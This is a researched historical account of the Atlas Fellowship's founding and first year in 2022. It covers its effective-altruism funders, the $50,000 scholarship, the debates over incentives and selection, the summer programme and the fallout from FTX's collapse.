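# The Atlas Fellowship: its founding and first year, 2022

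## What was the Atlas Fellowship, and who set it up?

The Atlas Fellowship was a scholarship and summer programme for high school students, held mainly in Berkeley, California. Jonas Vollmer, Sydney Von Arx and Ashley Lin started it in early 2022 with money from the grantmakers Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), Von Arx promised about 100 talented students from across the world a $50,000 scholarship and an all-expenses-paid summer programme. Atlas ran again in 2023 with a smaller scholarship. In the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), Vollmer told fellows and their parents that there would be no more programmes.

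### Effective altruism and its money

The fellowship's founders and funders came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. It began around 2010, and its early members mostly compared charities, asking for instance how many lives a donation would save if it were spent on malaria nets. Over the next decade, many of them came to care more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. They argued that extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, so someone who counts future people equally may value a tiny cut in its probability above any number of nets. Critics answer that nobody knows those probabilities, or how much a given project changes them, well enough to make the comparison. Several of the movement's largest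 donors were persuaded enough by the argument to fund work on the dangers of advanced AI and engineered pandemics.

Donors can buy mosquito nets from a supplier, but research on making powerful AI systems safe needs people able to do it, and there were few in the early 2020s. Donors therefore took an interest in paying for student groups, conferences and retreats, which the effective altruism movement calls community-building, hoping that some of the able young people who came would make a career of the problem.

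By 2022 the donors could afford a great deal of this. William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the movement's founders, described the growth in funding in *EA and the current funding situation* (2022). In 2013 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the Oxford charity that supports the movement's groups and conferences, worked from a badly lit room in an estate agent's basement. It could pay its starting salaries of £15,000 only because MacAskill had lent it his life savings of £7,000. By about 2020 Open Philanthropy could draw on some $14 billion from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later joined the donors, with an estimated net worth of $24 billion and plans to give nearly all of it away. MacAskill estimated that the donors would have to give about $2 billion a year just to spend the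 return on all this wealth. Fields such as AI risk had few organisations that could use that much money.

MacAskill argued for outreach based on its rate of return. He estimated that the movement had raised more than $30 billion for about $200 million of spending, or 150 to 1. Much of the $30 billion was the paper value of FTX, which vanished six months later, though MacAskill thought the ratio looked very good even without FTX. The ratio also measures money raised, not whether recruits go on to make anyone safer.

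MacAskill thought the new wealth made frugality and getting the most out of each dollar less important, and projects that could absorb much larger sums more important. He also thought it was often better to try something than to study it at length. But he warned against extravagance, because it put off morally serious people, especially on campuses. His essay was published in May, a month after Atlas's first deadline, so it cannot have prompted the project. However, he was also on the Future Fund's team, and the essay gives a fair idea of the mood in which two funders gave $10 million to an untried programme for teenagers.

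### The founders

Vollmer had spent years running EA organisations and giving out grants. According to his EA Forum profile, he trained in medicine and economics, then co-founded and co-directed the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group and grantmaker. It tries to prevent "s-risks" from AI, meaning futures that contain suffering on an enormous scale. He then became executive director of EA Funds in Oxford, which collects donations and lets specialist managers decide where they go. One of its funds pays for community-building, and Vollmer wrote up that fund's grants in May 2021, so he knew the field as a funder. His earlier forum posts include a report on a ballot initiative that, by his account, doubled Zurich's spending on development aid. After Atlas he turned to AI. A 2025 list on the blog Astral Codex Ten includes him on the team of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group,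 though he no longer appears on its core team list.

Von Arx's background was in student organising. The online directory The Org lists her as co-founder, in 2018, of a nonprofit that taught coding to about 70 children, most of them girls. She then studied at Stanford and helped run its EA group, which CEA later cited as a standout for its work in 2020. The best record of how she worked is Thomas Kwa's *Penn EA Residency Takeaways* (2021). In September 2021 she and Kwa, a student at Caltech, flew to Philadelphia to revive the dormant EA group at the University of Pennsylvania. Over three weeks they put in about 300 hours between them and collected about 900 email addresses at tables on campus. Von Arx held most of the one-to-one conversations, about 20 of an hour each, to look for students who might run the group. They finished with a weekend retreat for around 30 organisers from the region.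 Kwa thought the conversations and the retreat were the best use of their time. By November the group had six organisers and about 30 people on its introductory course.

Since Atlas, Von Arx has worked on AI safety. She was a member of the technical staff at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, where she did adversarial stress-testing. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, now lists her as founder and chief executive of Nightingale.

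Lin, one of the students the Penn visit brought in, was on a gap year and already knew Von Arx. She became the group's co-president. In her comments on the EA Forum, she recalled spending more than 20 hours a week on the residency and learning from the two visitors how to hold one-to-ones and run weekly dinners. She also cautioned readers against drawing too much from the Penn visit, because similar visits to other East Coast universities that autumn had gone less well and Penn had an organiser who knew Von Arx and had time to spare.

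According to Open Philanthropy, Lin had run online cultural exchange programmes for over 1,000 students from more than 35 countries. In 2022 she joined its Century Fellowship, a two-year award for people early in their careers who want to work on the century's large problems, and used it for projects to find and train talent, chiefly in India and China. Open Philanthropy discloses that Atlas, which she had helped to found, paid for her place. She was still recruiting for Atlas in April 2023, when she posted the second year's call, also titled *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, on the EA Forum.

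Omicron stopped the Penn group's weekly dinners, and Kwa later commented that there was basically no group left. Three of its half-dozen keenest members, including Lin, had dropped out of the university, two of them to work on talent search. Kwa thought they were probably doing more good than they could have done at Penn. He said that organisers more widely now cared less about having a group at every leading American university and more about a "global talent search" that would reach countries such as India and Brazil. They were also, he said, replacing weekly discussion courses with retreats and workshops.

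Atlas fits that description closely. The Org dates Von Arx's work on it from November 2021, two months after Penn, and the method is recognisably the same one of finding promising people, spending time with them one by one, and bringing them together for some days away from everything else. Atlas applied it to younger students across the world, with far more money. Penn's record was only partly encouraging. A group that looked like a clear success in November was gone within months, and whether that counted as failure depended on what its former members did next, which nobody could yet know.

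### Earlier programmes

The Atlas camp closely resembled two others, SPARC (the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition), which takes place in California, and ESPR (the European Summer Program on Rationality), which grew out of SPARC. Both are free and teach mathematically able teenagers reasoning skills, such as how to put a probability on a belief, how far to change it when new evidence comes in, and how to notice their own biases. Atlas taught much the same skills. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, from the second year, lists "epistemic rationality", the skill of forming accurate beliefs, first among the core subjects.

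Neither camp gives its students a large sum of money. The obvious precedent for doing so is the Thiel Fellowship, through which the investor Peter Thiel has since 2011 paid people in their teens and early twenties, for years at $100,000 each, to skip or leave university and build something. Thiel and the founders of Atlas both cared more about the young person than the plan, and both thought that competition for credentials wastes able people. But they disagreed about university, and Atlas let fellows spend the scholarship on tuition and offered to help them apply to leading American and British colleges.

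Progress studies was a less obvious influence. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed the field in 2019 to study why science, technology and living standards advance and how to speed that up. Vollmer told readers of the Progress Forum that it had partly inspired the content of Atlas, and that the unofficial working title had for a while been "Progress Fellowship". He had some reason to stress the tie to that audience, but there are traces of it elsewhere. On its website Atlas asked prospective applicants whether they ever wondered why the Enlightenment had not happened thousands of years earlier, and advertised discussion of what China's history could teach about ending poverty. Vollmer ended his closing letter with "3, 2, 1, progress". Lin also held a grant from Cowen's Emergent Ventures programme, and Cowen's blog reported the launch.

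### The launch grants

Two grants of $5 million funded the fellowship's start, and the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page lists no others up to July 2022. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made its grant in March 2022 through CEA. It said the grant was for "a summer program and scholarship funding for talented high school students", with the aim of "helping these students pursue highly impactful careers". It placed the grant under its work on "growing the community of people working to reduce global catastrophic risks", which include both existential risks and disasters that humanity would survive.

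The Future Fund, the grantmaking fund of FTX's foundation, launched publicly at the end of February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could in principle give away $1 billion. It was especially keen to fund "massively scalable" projects, meaning ones that could grow to make good use of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A month after the launch, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its team, announced Atlas on Twitter as an "extremely exciting new project". Marginal Revolution's *For high schoolers* (2022) reproduced his post.

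In its first progress report, in June 2022, the Future Fund described its $5 million grant to Atlas as support for "scholarships for talented and promising high school students" to spend on educational opportunities and a summer programme. By then the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The Atlas grant was just under 4 per cent of that total and about ten times the average.

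The fund gave out money in three ways. An open call drew over 1,700 applications, of which 69 won a total of about $26 million. More than 100 outsiders with their own budgets, whom the fund called regrantors, made another 168 grants worth about $31 million. The fund's staff found the other 25 grants, worth about $73 million. Atlas's grant was one of these, so it did not have to compete with the open-call applicants. The Future Fund said it had backed the staff's choices "because we became aware of them and thought they were good ideas". Atlas's grant was among the largest, behind those to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker ($15 million), CEA (about $14 million) and the vaccine company HelixNano ($10 million).

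Atlas was also the kind of project the fund had hoped to attract with its open call. The fund had asked for massively scalable projects but instead received requests for massive grants, some for hundreds of millions of dollars. It then explained that it wanted projects that started no larger than necessary and grew once they showed signs of traction, and it named Atlas as a clear example. Atlas did plan to grow, since Vollmer later wrote that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year. It is less clear that it started small, because a hundred scholarships of $50,000 come to $5 million, the full amount of one launch grant, excluding venue and travel costs.

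The two funders also described Atlas differently. The Future Fund mentioned education and a summer programme. Open Philanthropy mentioned both, but also counted the grant as a way to enlarge the community working on global catastrophes. Aschenbrenner's post offered "big-picture thinking about science, philosophy, and the future". These accounts are compatible, and a reader who knew effective altruism would have guessed Atlas's connection to it from the funders' names. But a sixteen-year-old in another country who first learned of Atlas from Aschenbrenner's post would probably have thought it was a generous scholarship with an unusual summer school attached.

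## What did it offer teenagers, and why $50,000?

Atlas was already taking applications when its founders announced it to their own circle. Aschenbrenner's post, which Marginal Revolution reproduced, went out on 29 March 2022 with a link and a deadline of 10 April. Five days later, with a week left to apply, Von Arx published *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI with many readers in effective altruism. The organisers then added another week, giving the closing date as 17 April in an outreach guide for friends and partners (Atlas Fellowship, 2022).

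That left 19 days from Aschenbrenner's post to reach teenagers across the world. Such a short window favours students who already follow the right people online or know an adult who does, although Atlas tried to reach beyond this group by offering $500 for a successful nomination.

### The offer

Von Arx invited applications from anyone in high school or aged 14 to 19, in any country. She confirmed to a reader that students who had not finished their first year of college could also apply. Besides the fellowships, of which there were about 100, Atlas promised $1,000 and free books to finalists, the applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship.

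One participant in *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, an EA Forum discussion of the movement's new wealth, estimated that the awards would total $5.5 million. That is $5 million for the fellowships and $1,000 for each of 500 finalists. Atlas was therefore planning to give more than half the money from its two launch grants directly to teenagers. The lowest-ranked fellowship winner would get fifty times as much as the highest-ranked applicant who missed out, though no selection process can tell two such people apart with much confidence.

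Von Arx did not ask for a plan in return. She wanted winners to stop worrying about money, deadlines and prestige and "just do something badass that actually matters". She especially hoped to help people whose goals would improve the world, but said the offer was not only for them.

### The founders' reasoning

Von Arx argued for Atlas on the grounds that many of the world's problems are "bottlenecked on talent", meaning that a lack of able people holds up progress on them. She wrote that much of the world's talent is in high school, where students spend their free time "rowing to get into Harvard" or proving their academic ability in other ways. She said Atlas would give them the intellectual environment, courage and resources to start on things that matter instead.

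She gave no evidence for the shortage of talent. AI safety did have more money than people able to use it, but the same claim is harder to make for global poverty, where donors can buy more bed nets. The Atlas Fellowship later listed global poverty among the challenges it wanted fellows to think about. Even in AI safety, the shortage was of trained researchers, and a seventeen-year-old may need most of a decade to become one. Reaching teenagers early helps only if it changes what they train for or helps them finish training sooner.

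The remark about rowing draws on the economic idea of a costly signal. An admissions officer can infer from years of early mornings on the river that an applicant is determined, because a less determined one would have given up. The rowing itself may be of no use to anyone. This fairly describes one kind of American applicant, but Atlas was recruiting worldwide. In India, for example, students compete for engineering places through entrance exams. Cramming for those may be a poor way to spend one's teens, but it does teach mathematics and physics. One reader thanked von Arx for pointing out how far grades, college applications and living costs crowd out more meaningful work, but she did not estimate how much time students lose to competing for college places, or what they would otherwise do with it.

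Atlas also risked adding to the problem. An award that goes to 100 students worldwide looks excellent on a college application. Students could therefore compete for it to improve their applications, and fellows could use the win to get further ahead in the competition that the founders wanted to free people from.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that money and good company would lead these students to work on important problems. SPARC and ESPR already offered the company without the money, so the $50,000 had to achieve something that a free summer program could not.

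It plausibly would for some students. A teenager whose family cannot pay for college may take a job every summer, or choose a degree for its starting salary, and $50,000 would reduce the pressure to do either. A teenager with rich parents doesn't face that pressure, and rows because Harvard has few places, which the scholarship cannot buy. Von Arx did not distinguish between these cases, and an equal award for everyone spends as much on the second student as on the first.

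This reasoning doesn't explain why the sum was $50,000. That is roughly a year's tuition at an expensive American university, and half of what the Thiel Fellowship paid. It was also enough to get people talking, which mattered because the new programme had less than three weeks to find applicants. It is doubtful that the sum had to be so large. During the dispute over Atlas in February 2023, an EA Forum participant asked whether $25,000 would have drawn 80 or 90 per cent of the same people. By then a separate programme, Atlas India, was offering $12,000. For its second year, Atlas offered $10,000 and a free 11-day programme, according to Lin's *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. Atlas had meanwhile lost one of its two funders when FTX collapsed, so the cut may have reflected what it could afford more than a change of mind about what attracts talented teenagers.

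The best argument for a large award came from outside the organisation. *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, in which a participant added up the awards, suggested that Atlas was looking for altruistically minded geniuses of high school age to introduce to effective altruism. It said this could be defended as hits-based giving, which means funding many risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes will make up for the failures. The awards for the cohort came to $5.5 million, so a single fellow who went on to do something worth $10 million to the donors would justify them even if the other 99 did nothing unusual.

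The calculation works only if the fellow would not have done it anyway. That condition is especially hard to meet for programmes that pick exceptional people, who tend to do well with or without help. An alumnus's success is therefore weak evidence for the scholarship unless one can say what the money changed. The same participant had not found the hits-based argument on Atlas's website, and thought that judging the programme would require watching how fellows spent the money and what they accomplished over the next ten years.

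### The terms of the scholarship

Atlas explained the terms in an FAQ on its website, and readers copied the main passages to the EA Forum that spring. Atlas said winners should treat the money as "professional development funding". Its examples were travel, textbooks, technology, college tuition and supplementing an unpaid internship. It also promised continuing guidance on managing and spending the money.

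Fellows under 18 would have to wait for the scholarship. Atlas would place a "taxed" amount in a trust that its own team managed. The wording leaves it unclear whether the fellow would end up with $50,000 or with what remained of it after tax. On turning 18, the fellow could either take the whole scholarship as a lump sum or send Atlas a request each year, stating an amount and a purpose, and receive the remainder after finishing an undergraduate degree.

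Requesting the money each year meant more paperwork than taking $50,000 at once, but Atlas said it would help fellows avoid losing financial aid. American colleges often reduce their own aid when a student wins money elsewhere, a practice known as scholarship displacement. If a college offering a student $30,000 a year learns of an outside award of $10,000 and cuts its aid to $20,000, the college saves $10,000 and the student gains nothing. With yearly requests, a fellow could draw small amounts for things the college did not cover and collect the rest after graduation, when there was no longer any aid to reduce.

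The trust does not fit the founders' reasoning well, however. Von Arx wanted to free students from the contest for college places while they were still in high school, but a fifteen-year-old winner could not use the money for three years, by which time the contest would be over. Until then, the scholarship might reassure a student worried about tuition fees, but it could not pay for a laptop or a research trip. By 2023 the Atlas Fellowship also advertised a fund that made quick grants to fellows and invested in their start-ups, which seems better suited to a sixteen-year-old with a project under way.

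### The dispute over "no strings attached"

Around the launch, two people on the EA Forum described the scholarship as money with "no strings attached". One was commenting in the thread *I feel anxious that there is all this money around*, which had begun by 31 March. This critic dropped the phrase after being corrected by someone who had read the FAQ, but still asked for more public analysis of Atlas and FTX's other initiatives.

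The other was a user called CitizenTen, whose post "The Vultures Are Circling" was drawing replies by 6 April. CitizenTen was worried about how easy money affects applicants. Funders had to judge whether young people cared about the world's problems from what they said and did, and bigger awards gave applicants more reason to say and do the right things. CitizenTen cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. CitizenTen had heard of people who boasted of feigning an interest to get a grant, and of online groups devoted to gaming the application process. The post's main example of a prize big enough to make people drop their scruples about cheating was Atlas's $50,000, since it was more than most adults earn in a year.

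CitizenTen opposed stricter grantmaking, arguing that the case for taking risks had not changed, and opposed tests of loyalty to effective altruism, saying they would drive out people who think for themselves. CitizenTen conceded that giving sixteen-year-olds large sums without oversight was "a bad PR story waiting to happen", but defended grants to the young by pointing out that Alexander Hamilton had been running a business at that age. CitizenTen offered no solution, and asked readers to suggest one while the problem was still small.

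Several readers asked for evidence. CitizenTen replied that it was "just hearsay, anecdotes, and people that I've talked to", that the behaviour was not yet at all common, and that naming sources would have exposed them. None of the anecdotes concerned an identifiable Atlas applicant. The post is therefore weak evidence of what was happening in April 2022. Its argument about incentives does not depend on the anecdotes, though, and some replies strengthened it. One reader recalled that $50,000 was more than their household earned in a year, and thought that plenty of schoolmates would have worked extremely hard to win it.

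Another doubted that grantmakers could tell sincere teenagers from insincere ones, because people that age have had little chance to prove their commitment by sacrificing something. This is a problem for Von Arx's complaint about costly signals, which waste time but are hard to fake. A programme that wants students to stop sending them needs another way to learn who is serious. The same reader also feared that honest but impressionable applicants who think certain beliefs win scholarships may keep quiet about their doubts, and that a funder would never notice.

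Atlas had some protection against this, since Von Arx had not required an altruistic goal and cleverness is hard to fake. But anyone who looked up the two funders could guess which interests would be well received.

One of Atlas's co-founders, who was busy running a workshop, replied briefly that the scholarship was "for educational purposes only" and asked to be told of any text that implied otherwise. Readers pointed to the FAQ. One concluded that fellows aged 18 or older could spend the money on anything they could plausibly defend as professional development, and that "no strings attached" was not quite right but closer to the truth than the co-founder's description. Another noted that nobody seemed to check how fellows spent a lump sum once they received it, so a dishonest applicant could spend it on anything.

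The readers had the stronger argument. Atlas did state a purpose for the money and made younger fellows wait for it, so CitizenTen's phrase was wrong about the terms as written. But the purpose included business travel and internships as well as education, and Atlas only advised winners on how they "should" treat the money. The passages that readers quoted include no requirement to report spending and no penalty for misusing the money. Even a fellow who chose yearly requests would eventually receive the remainder, with no stated limit on its use. Atlas may have imposed firmer conditions in practice. By February 2023, a critic with friends among the fellows understood that they could spend the scholarship only on "academic" expenses and had to justify travel.

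Restricting the scholarship to tuition would have done little to deter insincere applicants. If parents have saved $50,000 for college and a scholarship covers the fees, the family can spend the savings on whatever it likes, so a tuition-only award would tempt an insincere applicant from that family almost as much as cash. The restriction would also have hurt poor students whose colleges already covered their fees. A tuition-only scholarship might be worth nothing to them, while money for a laptop, a flight or an unpaid internship could make a real difference.

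## How were the first fellows chosen, and what did they do in summer 2022?

### Nominations

Atlas offered $500 to anyone who nominated a student it later chose, provided the student had not already applied, according to the Atlas Fellowship's outreach guide. If all of the hundred or so planned fellows had come in this way, the rewards would have cost about $50,000, the same as one scholarship.

A reader of Von Arx's announcement worried that the money would tempt people to write glowing references for weak students. The founders replied that nominations played no part in admissions and that the application form did not ask for one. Nominators therefore had no reason to exaggerate, but they still had a reason to submit many names, since they lost nothing by a bad guess. Teachers and coaches who already knew many strong students were best placed to do this.

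Word of the fellowship seems to have spread through schools and academic olympiads. The Perse School, a fee-paying school in Cambridge, England, reported in 2022 that Atlas had picked four of its pupils. Three had heard about the fellowship from the assistant director of studies, and the fourth from a languages teacher after taking part in the UK Linguistics Olympiad. Four of about a hundred places is a lot for one school, which suggests that having an adult at school who knew about Atlas helped a lot. A critic with friends among the fellows wrote in February 2023 that many fellows seemed to have come through olympiad circles around the world.

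### The application

In 2022, applicants filled in a short form that took less than an hour, then a longer one that took three to five hours. Atlas invited some of them to an interview. It promised that there would be no essays.

The short form tested reasoning. The Atlas Fellowship's website gave a sample problem in which Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has gene A, Aisha and Darius do not, and nobody knows whether Carmen has it. Applicants had to decide whether anyone with the gene is analysing someone without it. They could answer "yes", "no" or "can't say", according to Lumiere Education's *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow*.

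The answer is yes, whether or not Carmen has the gene. If she has it, she is a carrier analysing Darius, who lacks it. If she lacks it, Brett, who is a carrier, is analysing her. "Can't say" is a tempting answer because the missing fact about Carmen seems to matter. The puzzle closely resembles an older one about married and unmarried people looking at each other, which most people get wrong, so an applicant who liked reading about cognitive biases may well have recognised it.

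Atlas may have set this puzzle in either 2022 or 2023. Lumiere Education, a company that sells research programmes to high school students, attributed it to "last year's application" in an article that gives the 2023 scholarship as $10,000 and looks ahead to 2024.

The questions the Perse pupils described are from 2022. For one, applicants had to predict the world's population in the year 3000 and could include "digital people", which one pupil explained as human brains uploaded to computers. That pupil's upper estimate was 50 quintillion, about six billion times the number of people alive today. For another, applicants had to choose an unsolved problem and describe how they would start on it. The pupil who recalled this question thought the selectors cared more about the thought process than the answer. In the online interviews, the pupils either expanded on what they had written or worked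 on new problems on the spot, in subjects from physics to economics.

Nobody can check an estimate for the year 3000, so the selectors presumably looked at how applicants broke the question down and how wide a range they gave. Applicants who had read effective altruists' writing about the far future had a head start. Those writers had been discussing digital people for years, so their readers would have seen at once why the number could be so large.

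Atlas did not ask applicants for the usual personal statement. One fellow, whom Atlas later hired as a junior counsellor, recalled in February 2023 that applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk. The counsellor thought that $50,000 gave them a strong reason to understand the essay's argument and build a thoughtful counterargument. Many of the olympiad students who applied had probably never considered the subject in depth. On this view, the prize led everyone who reached this stage to read the essay carefully, including those who won nothing.

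This is plausible, but a student can also study an argument closely to win a prize and forget it by autumn, and nobody seems to have followed up with the unsuccessful applicants to find out. In April 2022, readers had worried that honest applicants would hide their doubts to please the funders. If Atlas did reward good counterarguments, that would have eased the worry but not removed it, since applicants still had to guess how much disagreement the selectors would like.

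### What the selectors wanted

The Atlas Fellowship listed four traits on its website, in a passage that is hard to date, and said that a promising applicant probably had at least three. One was intellectual ability, which applicants could show through olympiad medals, original research, a serious personal project or a score of at least 1500 out of 1600 on the SAT, the American college entrance test. Another was "agency", which meant inventing and pursuing one's own solutions without being told to. The other two were curiosity and "an affinity for truth", which includes changing one's mind when the evidence contradicts it. Atlas encouraged students without medals or scores to try the problems, and said that those who could solve them would do well.

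Similarly, a Perse pupil, though very focused on mathematics, thought the selectors wanted people who had gone out of their way to do their own thing.

In April 2023, in the second year's *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the organisers wrote that admissions selected for rationality, intelligence and agency, and not for "value alignment", effective altruists' term for sharing their movement's goals. None of the 2022 application questions that applicants have described contradicts this. But another, stricter list on the website also asked for an interest in "rationality and cognition", such as enjoying conversation about cognitive biases or reading about economics, AI and philosophy. Teenagers with those interests don't necessarily agree with effective altruists, but they are much more likely than most to have come across them.

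One finalist, who had also attended a rationality camp, complained in 2023 that applicants had to frame their answers to suit the organisers' way of thinking, and that students at elite schools learned this style of writing more easily. This is a fair worry about any written test with no right answers, but it applied less to the short puzzles and the problems that interviewers set on the spot.

Atlas also awarded the money before it had spent any time with the winners. This surprised another participant in the 2023 dispute, who had helped to run several camps for talented students, because staff can judge people much better after a summer together. But if Atlas had waited, students competing for $50,000 would have treated the camp as an eleven-day audition. They might have been slow to admit confusion or defend an odd belief, both of which Atlas wanted them to practise.

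### The 2022 cohort

The Atlas Fellowship later counted 111 fellows from 18 countries across five 11-day programmes in 2022. The organisers do not appear to have published how many came from each country, what their families earned or how many students applied. Lumiere Education reports 128 fellows from over 7,000 applicants, an acceptance rate of 1.8 per cent, but it names no source and counts 17 more fellows than Atlas does.

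Atlas advertised four sessions at Piedmont Commons, a building next to the University of California's Berkeley campus. They ran from 12 to 23 June, 3 to 14 July, 17 to 28 July and 14 to 25 August. In *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, the organisers wrote that the first year's five programmes were "in Berkeley and near Oxford", so the fifth was probably near Oxford.

The Oxford session may have been Atlas India, which offered about 20 awards of $12,000. That would fit the average session size, since 111 fellows across five sessions is about 22 each. But the Oxford session could equally have taken ordinary fellows, with Atlas India counted separately. There would then have been about 130 award winners in total, close to Lumiere's figure.

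Little else is known about Atlas India. The stricter list of traits on the website includes a top-1,000 rank in India's JEE-Main, an entrance exam for engineering colleges, so Atlas may have written that list for Indian applicants. The reason for the smaller award is unclear. $12,000 covers much of the cost of an Indian university but little of the cost of an American one, and Atlas was offering to help its fellows get into American universities.

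### Eleven days of reasoning and betting

The most detailed record of the teaching is a set of planning notes by Manifold, a company that runs a website where people bet play money on future events. Atlas wanted a private version of the site for each of its four Berkeley cohorts, with an expected 20 to 30 students per cohort, and the two sides had informally agreed on a price of $15,000. Some of these plans may have changed by the summer.

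Staff wanted fellows to get into the habit of betting on their beliefs. They would forbid bets in dollars and have everyone use an internal currency called "clips", an idea inspired by the culture of the trading firm Jane Street. Fellows could carry clips as beads in a drawstring bag or keep a balance on Discord, a chat service, and instructors would exchange one for the other. Fellows would earn clips mainly by turning up to daily challenges, but also by solving puzzles, and could spend them on prizes such as a tungsten cube.

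On the third day an instructor would explain prediction markets, including how someone should bet if they believe something is 70 per cent likely. Suppose a contract pays 100 clips if dinner is served on time and nothing if it is late. To someone who thinks dinner has a 70 per cent chance of being on time, the contract is worth 70 clips on average, so they should buy it at 50 and refuse it at 80. If they hesitate at 50, they may be less confident than they thought. When many people trade the same contract, buyers push the price up and sellers push it down, so the price comes to combine what they all know.

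Manifold planned some questions that would settle within an hour and others that would run through the camp, including whether dinner would be on time. Quick answers help learners find out that they were overconfident while they still remember why. Manifold also considered giving each fellow a fixed balance of 1,000 with no way to top it up, so that a careless bettor would have to sit out later trades.

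In a market of two dozen teenagers, one confident trader can set the price. A fellow from India remembered finding arbitrages in prediction markets, meaning combinations of bets that make a profit whatever happens. For example, if a "yes" contract costs 60 clips in one place and a "no" contract on the same event costs 30 in another, buying both costs 90 and is certain to pay 100. So at least some of the fellows did trade and learned to spot inconsistent prices.

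The same fellow recalled playing board games and laser tag, experimenting with AI models and debating "our wackiest beliefs", and another praised the emphasis on casual discussion. These accounts are good evidence of what fellows did, but they come from testimonials that the organisers chose for the Atlas Fellowship's website, so they are a poor guide to how many fellows enjoyed it.

More than 80 per cent of fellows responded to anonymous surveys, and they rated their satisfaction at 9 out of 10 both straight after the programme and several months later, according to *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*. Atlas had also asked fellows before they came how often they used certain reasoning techniques in everyday life, such as noticing when something does not make sense, adjusting how confident they are in a belief, and finding the "crux" of a disagreement, the point on which someone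 would change their mind. The median fellow went from using them about once a month to about once a week.

Fellows reported this increase themselves, and the course had taught them the techniques' names and that they should use them, so some of the increase may come from noticing and labelling what they already did. Fellows were also not compared with applicants who had narrowly missed a place. The organisers' impression was more restrained than the ratings. They thought the programme had been fairly transformative for about 30 per cent of fellows, for example because adults had taken these fellows' arguments seriously for the first time.

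### How much of it was about AI?

AI risk was part of the programme in 2022, starting with the application essay. Two testimonials from that year's fellows mention AI safety or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most things people can. The junior counsellor, who had attended the first session and taught at the last two, also said the programme exposed students to arguments about the risk from AGI. By the counsellor's account, fellows did not ignore the lessons, though they could have, since they had already won their scholarships. Most of those the counsellor stayed in touch with were still interested in AI risk the following February, though the counsellor admitted that these friends might not be typical.

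The counsellor also said that the curriculum had many other parts and that Atlas did not exist just to produce AI researchers. Without a timetable, the number of hours spent on AI is unknown. Fellows evidently spent more time on it than a teenager would have expected from Aschenbrenner's post on Marginal Revolution, which did not mention AI.

The website's promise of a "special focus on artificial intelligence" dates from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT had made AI a common topic of conversation. Even then, the organisers listed AGI risk among the electives, alongside game theory, climate change and ending poverty, while the core classes covered reasoning, markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. They wrote in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that they were trying to develop students' thinking and enterprise, not change their career plans. That is hard to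 reconcile with Open Philanthropy's aim of getting more people to work on global catastrophic risks. A programme could do both if students who learned to reason well tended to choose that work themselves, and Open Philanthropy was in effect betting that they would.

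## Was the money well spent, and what became of the programme?

### After FTX collapsed

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, eleven weeks after the summer's last session in Berkeley. Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund's leaders resigned that week and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants.

Atlas could not count on keeping its $5 million, even if FTX had already paid it, because a bankrupt company's estate can often reclaim gifts made shortly before the failure. Some of the money had gone through Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects. On the EA Forum, a reader of the court papers counted $2.5 million for Atlas among the FTX money this charity had received in 2022. A year after the collapse, FTX asked a Delaware judge to approve a settlement in which Effective Ventures US would return more than $22.5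 million (Cameron, 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). That was everything the charity had received from FTX in 2022, so the estate in effect recovered half of Atlas's grant. Someone in the same discussion wrote that this would not leave Atlas short.

There is no record of what happened to the other $2.5 million. FTX may have failed before paying it, or Atlas may have received it by another route. The answer isn't clear from the tax filings. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a profile compiled from those filings, lists $11.3 million in grants to Atlas across 2023 and 2024, but most of it came from institutions that pass on other people's money.

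Open Philanthropy gave Atlas another $1.8 million in December 2022, this time for general support, and $2 million in 2023, bringing its three grants to $8.8 million. The two later grants together were smaller than the FTX grant, and Open Philanthropy did not say whether it meant them to replace it. Von Arx left in mid-December 2022, according to the fellow who had worked as a junior counsellor.

### The February 2023 critique

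The December grant led to the longest public argument about Atlas. A student read about the grant in a newsletter and asked on the EA Forum why high school students needed $50,000 each. Atlas had rejected the student, but the student had attended SPARC and had friends among the fellows.

The critic put the total for prizes at $6.74 million, including Atlas India's awards, the finalists' prizes and $1 million for the fund that backed fellows' projects. The critic estimated that each fellow cost $80,000 to $90,000, including instructors, venues and travel, and calculated that the same money would have saved more than 20 lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that buys bed nets.

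The estimate was probably about right. The $10 million of launch grants comes to about $90,000 for each of the 111 fellows, or less if Atlas did not spend it all on the first cohort. In 2023, Atlas's expenses were $4.5 million, according to Intellispect, a site that summarises charities' tax filings. Atlas took about 120 fellows that year, so it spent roughly $38,000 on each, including a $10,000 scholarship. If the other $28,000 was typical, adding it to the 2022 scholarship of $50,000 gives a cost of about $78,000 per fellow in the first year. This is rough, because the 2023 expenses also include finalists' prizes and any grants to fellows' projects.

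On these figures, halving the $50,000 award would have cut the cost per fellow by only about a third. Forum commenters argued mostly about the scholarship, but $28,000 per fellow is a lot to spend on eleven days of teaching and related support.

### Would less money have drawn the same students?

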